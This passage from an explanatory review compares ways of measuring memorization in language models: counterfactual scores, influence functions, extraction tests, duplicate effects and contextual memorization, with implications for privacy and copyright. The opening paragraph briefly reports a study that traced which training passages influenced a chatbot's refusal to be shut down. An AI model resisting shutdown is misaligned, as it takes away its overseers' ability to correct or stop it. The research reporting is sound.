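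In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for training passages that influenced a chatbot's refusal to be shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the refusal but had little or no connection in meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential passages shared few words with the refusal but had a similar theme. They included a scene from a novel in which a computer named Hal pleads with its human crew, and a story about a man close to death in the desert.

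Grosse and colleagues also translated the refusal into Korean and Turkish. The English passages that most influenced the original had almost no influence on the translations in the 810-million-parameter model, but their influence increased with model size. Both results fit the conjecture. But word order still mattered in the largest models. A passage influenced the completion "George Washington" only if a phrase such as "first President of the United States" came before the name. When the researchers reversed the order, the influence fell to nearly zero.

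They also found that influence was spread over many passages, with none dominating. This complicates the conjecture, because a model that learns from meaning can learn the same thing from more documents, so each may matter less. Max-influence could therefore be lower in a large model even if more of the influence came through meaning.

These results depend on how well influence functions approximate retraining, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they do so poorly for neural networks. The method instead approximates a small adjustment to the finished model that fits the added text better while keeping the parameters and other predictions close to what they were. Grosse and colleagues checked their calculations against that adjustment, not against models trained without the text. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the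 method performed poorly in most of their tests. One of their explanations is that a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compared influence functions with retraining. They chose a grammatical construction or a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that contained it. For test sentences that only the full model handled correctly, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact.

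Results for facts in larger models are also mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Ruis and colleagues (2025), using models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. This could mean that influence functions miss the documents that matter, or that models learn facts partly from documents that do not state them. Only retraining could show which explanation is right, and the retraining checks so far have used small models and removed whole groups of sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues used the small and medium versions of GPT-2. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* describes a similar check with 270 retrained models of 67 million parameters, which would not have been feasible with much larger models.

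The most direct evidence about meaning comes from Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*. They compared the gradients of 1,000 English web texts with those of the same texts in Chinese, French and German. A small training step on $x$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on $x'$ by approximately

$$-\eta\, \nabla L(x)^\top \nabla L(x')$$

so if the gradients point in similar directions, training on one text improves predictions for the other. In smaller models, a text and its translation often had no more similar gradients than two unrelated English texts. In more capable models, the gradients of translations were consistently more similar.

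This supports the conjecture for translations, but Kazdan and colleagues did not test paraphrases in the same language. Gradients also describe a single training step, while counterfactual influence depends on all of training. If translations come to act as duplicates in large models, they should also lower counterfactual memorization. A model trained without an English article could learn much of its content from a French version, so the article would score low even if no other document shared its wording.

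## How the score differs from measuring what a model can recite

Extraction-based memorization, which Zhang and colleagues call generation-time memorization, means that a model's output reproduces training text. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, describe several versions of it. In the version called discoverable memorization, the researcher gives the model the beginning of a training text, usually 50 tokens, and counts the text as memorized if the model continues it exactly, usually for another 50. Extractable memorization concerns an attacker who does not have the training data and must find a prompt that works. Approximate versions also accept near-copies, for instance outputs with a BLEU score above 0.75. (BLEU measures the overlap in short word sequences between two texts, from 0 to 1.)

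These tests all show whether a model can reproduce a text, while counterfactual memorization shows whether training on one particular copy of the text changed the model's predictions. A text can score high on both measures, on only one, or on neither.

| | High counterfactual score | Low counterfactual score |
|---|---|---|
| **The model can recite it** | A letter from a single web page that the model has learned word for word | A software licence that appears in thousands of files |
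| **The model cannot recite it** | A news report that the model predicts much better after training on it, but still with many mistakes | Garbled text that the model fails to learn |

Zhang and colleagues stress that the two measures can agree, since a model may well generate a rare text with a high score if someone prompts it in the right way. They argue this but did not measure it, and a high score alone does not guarantee recitation. If a model always outputs its most probable token, it reproduces a 50-token passage only if all 50 of its top guesses are right. For the invented news report with an IN accuracy of 0.62, the chance of 50 correct guesses in a row would be about $0.62^{50}$, or 4 in 100 billion, if mistakes were spread at random. Real mistakes cluster, so the model might still recite an easy passage within the report.

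### Repeated text

Duplicates lower the counterfactual score and make recitation more likely. The earlier calculation for a text with a single near-duplicate extends to a text with $k$ extra exact copies. Assume again that each model trains on 25% of the documents and that one copy has the full effect. Let $a$ be the accuracy of models that trained on at least one copy and $b$ the accuracy of models that trained on none. All the IN models reach $a$. An OUT model also reaches $a$ unless its subset lacks every other copy, which happens with probability $0.75^k$. The score is therefore

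$$\text{mem}(x) = 0.75^k\,(a-b)$$

A text with five extra copies in the training data would keep 24% of the score it would have had alone, and one with ten would keep 6%. These figures come from a calculation, not an experiment. In practice, further copies usually strengthen memorization, so the text's own copy still adds to it and real scores should fall more slowly.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the effect in RealNews, counting two articles as near-duplicates if their edit similarity exceeded 0.7. About 38,000 of 2.01 million articles had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, the correlation between an article's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39. The direction is as expected, but this number accounts for only about 15% of the variation in scores within the group. A correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line fits, and the expected relationship is a steep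 drop that levels off, so a moderate correlation is unsurprising. More than 98% of the articles had no near-duplicate, so near-duplicates cannot explain why their scores differ.

Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies, including one by Carlini and colleagues from 2022, which found that extraction increases with repetition. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that extraction increases with both repetition and model size.

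Deduplicating C4 hardly changed the distribution of scores, partly because the threshold for removal was cautious and partly because repeated text tends to score low. Deduplication removes texts that have near-duplicates, so it mostly removes low-scoring texts and leaves almost all the high-scoring ones. Four of the placeholder pages that survived deduplication scored between 0.02 and 0.04, and their edit distances were close to the threshold for removal.

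More thorough deduplication could raise some counterfactual scores while making recitation less likely. By the calculation above, removing five of six identical copies would raise the remaining copy's score about fourfold.

### Low scores for text that models can recite

This behaviour is a problem for anyone who uses the score to find privacy risks. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov et al., 2025) demonstrated it with 1,000 fine-tuned versions of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. Each model trained on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 came from 100 questions that each appeared five times, once with the true answer and four times with one token of the answer replaced by a random one.

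Meeus and colleagues measured self-influence as the difference in loss between OUT and IN models. To test recitation, they gave a model the question and compared its answer with the true one.

| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU overlap with the true answer | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

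The records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of the unique records but five times the overlap. An auditor who ranked records by self-influence would have put the unique records first, even though they were less exposed. The average overlap of 0.363 is well below the 0.75 threshold for approximate memorization, but overlap varied widely between records (standard deviation 0.313).

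The results also suggest that the simple calculation exaggerates the effect of duplicates. With four near-duplicates and each model training on half of the data, it predicts that self-influence will fall to $0.5^4$, or about 6%, of its value for a unique record, but self-influence fell only to 35%. The altered answers were probably imperfect substitutes for the true one, and training on several versions probably had more effect than training on one.

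Meeus and colleagues propose looking at every training text's influence on a target record, not just the record's influence on itself (its self-influence). A unique record's self-influence is far larger than the other influences on it, whereas a record with near-duplicates has several similarly large influences. They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by looking for images whose largest influence barely exceeded the second largest. In the clearest case, an image had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

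This remedy needs no extra models, but it works best when a text has few duplicates. If a text had 50 extra copies and each model trained on a quarter of the data, almost every model would have seen some copy, and no single copy would have much influence. The distribution would look like that of a text models can predict from general patterns. To measure the effect of a widely repeated text, researchers would have to leave out all its copies together.

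Zhang and colleagues built the score to discount repeated text. A low value for a duplicated record is not an error, because deleting one of five versions changes little. The objection from Meeus and colleagues is still a sound warning that a model may be able to leak text that has a low score.

### Text that models recite after its removal

Extraction has the opposite weakness, because a model can sometimes recite text it never trained on. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They trained models of about 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases where it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences. The researchers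 then deleted every exact occurrence of the recorded 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. When Liu and colleagues deleted every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a recorded sequence, the models still completed about 1%. Liu and colleagues took a random sample of the sequences the models still completed and found near-duplicates of every one in the original data. With the strictest filter, more of these sequences were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The models had therefore learned from near-copies or continued obvious patterns, and Liu and colleagues found no case of more creative generalization.

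Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment while training a version of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. They removed from the training data all exact occurrences of 1,000 sequences that an earlier copy of the model could recite. The new model still completed 74.4% of them, although the paper's supplement gives the figure only as "above 60%". Many of the texts the earlier copy could recite were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions. This may be why the figure is higher than 40%.

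If a model can recite a sequence even when every exact copy has been removed from its training data, it could presumably also recite it when just one copy has been removed, so the sequence's counterfactual score should be low. The sequences that the new models could no longer complete probably required exact copies in the training data, but the models may have failed on some of them by chance.

A sequence that occurs only once in the training data may still be easy to predict. Tiwari and colleagues applied their test for common text to a public set of such sequences, which other researchers had assembled for a contest in extracting training data. About 40% were common enough to fail the test.

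Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, accept that models can exactly reproduce text they did not train on, but argue that extraction can still be good evidence of memorization. They count a text as part of the training data even if the data contain only a near-duplicate of it, which covers many of the cases Liu and colleagues found. They also require a comparison with similar texts the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training data were collected.

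In their test, a researcher computes the probability that the model generates each of these control texts and claims memorization only for a text that the model is more likely to generate than nearly all the controls. With 99 controls and a permitted false-positive rate of 1%, for example, the text must be more probable than every control. The test prevents a researcher from claiming memorization when the model merely repeats a passage from its prompt, because the model does this equally well with seen and unseen passages.

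Comparing a model's recitation of training text with its recitation of unseen text matters most for short passages. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model exactly reproduced 7.54% of 10-token passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data, but also about 1.84% of passages from articles it had not seen. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore text the model could predict without having seen it.

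Zhang and colleagues compare different models on the same text. Cooper and colleagues instead compare different texts on one model, which requires no retraining, so researchers can use their method on a released model. But the method depends on how well the control texts match the text in question, and it cannot identify which copy the model learned from.

### Comparison with the best prediction without the text

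Counterfactual memorization can also count something other than what a model learned from a text. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Ghosh, Das and colleagues point out that when a model is trained without a text, its loss on that text first falls as it learns the language, then rises as it overfits to other texts. Their alternative, contextual memorization, uses the lowest loss on the text that such a model reaches during training.

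Let $L^{\text{in}}_e$ and $L^{\text{out}}_e$ be the losses on a text after $e$ epochs of training with it and without it. Ghosh and colleagues define the two scores as

$$\text{mem}_{\text{counterfactual}} = \frac{L^{\text{out}}_e - L^{\text{in}}_e}{L^{\text{out}}_e} \qquad \text{mem}_{\text{contextual}} = \frac{\min_{t} L^{\text{out}}_{t} - L^{\text{in}}_e}{\min_{t} L^{\text{out}}_{t}}$$

and set a score to zero until its numerator becomes positive. Suppose that the loss without the text falls to 2.0 and then climbs to 3.0, while the loss with the text ends at 1.5. At the end of training, the counterfactual score is 1.5/3.0, or 0.5, and the contextual score is 0.5/2.0, or 0.25. The contextual score can never be the higher of the two, because the lowest loss without the text cannot exceed the loss at any particular epoch. For the same reason, contextual memorization never begins earlier.

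The difference matters for Zhang and colleagues' results because their models kept training long after they had begun to overfit. Some of each text's score may reflect the OUT models getting worse at predicting unseen text. The size of this effect is unknown, but a contextual version of the score would remove it.

Ghosh and colleagues compared these measures with a recitation-based one, which counts a string as memorized once its training loss falls below a fixed threshold. They fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B on strings of symbols from an artificial language. They had written the language's grammar, so they could control how often each string occurred. For three strings, from most to least frequent, recitation-based memorization began at epochs 6, 10 and 12. Counterfactual and contextual memorization began in the reverse order, with the rarest string first.

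Leftover copies of the string cannot explain the reversal, because the comparison models trained on none. The frequent string used grammatical rules that many other strings shared, so a model could learn to predict it well without seeing it. The reversal did not always occur. The order was different in one of the other languages, and when Ghosh and colleagues compared the most frequent tenth of strings with the least frequent tenth, counterfactual and contextual memorization were nearly equal in the two groups.

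As the training set grew from 16 to 1,024 strings, recitation-based memorization increased while counterfactual and contextual memorization decreased. Models trained on more strings learned the language better, so they could predict more strings without having seen them.

### Privacy, copyright and the study of learning

Extraction is the better measure of whether a model will reveal someone's phone number. If the number appears on ten web pages, each page may have a counterfactual score near zero even though the model can recite the number. Exact matching can miss leaks too. Satvaty and colleagues describe a model that reveals a person's number in a sentence that isn't in the training data. The counterfactual score is more useful for testing whether an outsider could detect that a record was in the training data, or whether deleting the record would make a difference. If several documents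 contain the same private information, researchers should leave them all out of training together and measure accuracy on the private tokens alone.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that measuring recitation overstates privacy risks. They took 10,000 strings that Pythia-1B could recite and tested them on OLMo-1B, a model trained on a different dataset. OLMo-1B predicted 52% of them with at least 90% accuracy, and the examples they inspected contained no private information. They conclude that many of the strings are predictable from context. But the examples include a passage from the Bible and a standard software licence, which OLMo-1B could easily have memorized from copies in its training data. The experiment therefore shows that much recited text is common, but not that a model could predict it without ever seeing a copy.

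For copyright, extraction with matched controls is usually more informative than the counterfactual score. A popular novel may appear in a corpus many times, in whole or in part, so removing one copy would change little even if the model could reproduce long passages. Cooper and colleagues also distinguish memorizing a passage from being able to generate it in practice. For Llama 3.1 70B, they count a 50-token passage from a book as memorized if the model's probability of generating it exceeds a threshold, which they calculated to be between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. A probability of $10^{-27}$ corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.29 per token, but it is too low for anyone to obtain the whole passage by sampling. They therefore reserve "extractable" for memorized passages that a model is almost certain to generate within a realistic number of attempts.

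The counterfactual and contextual measures are better than recitation for studying how models learn because they account for what a model can learn from other texts. The counterfactual score suits questions about the value of a single example, such as those raised by Feldman's long-tail theory. The contextual score is better for separating memorization from learning the language, but computing it exactly requires retraining for every text. Zhang and colleagues could approximate it for all texts at once using their random subsets. They already measured scores at several points in training, so they could compare each text's final IN accuracy with its best OUT accuracy at any of those points.
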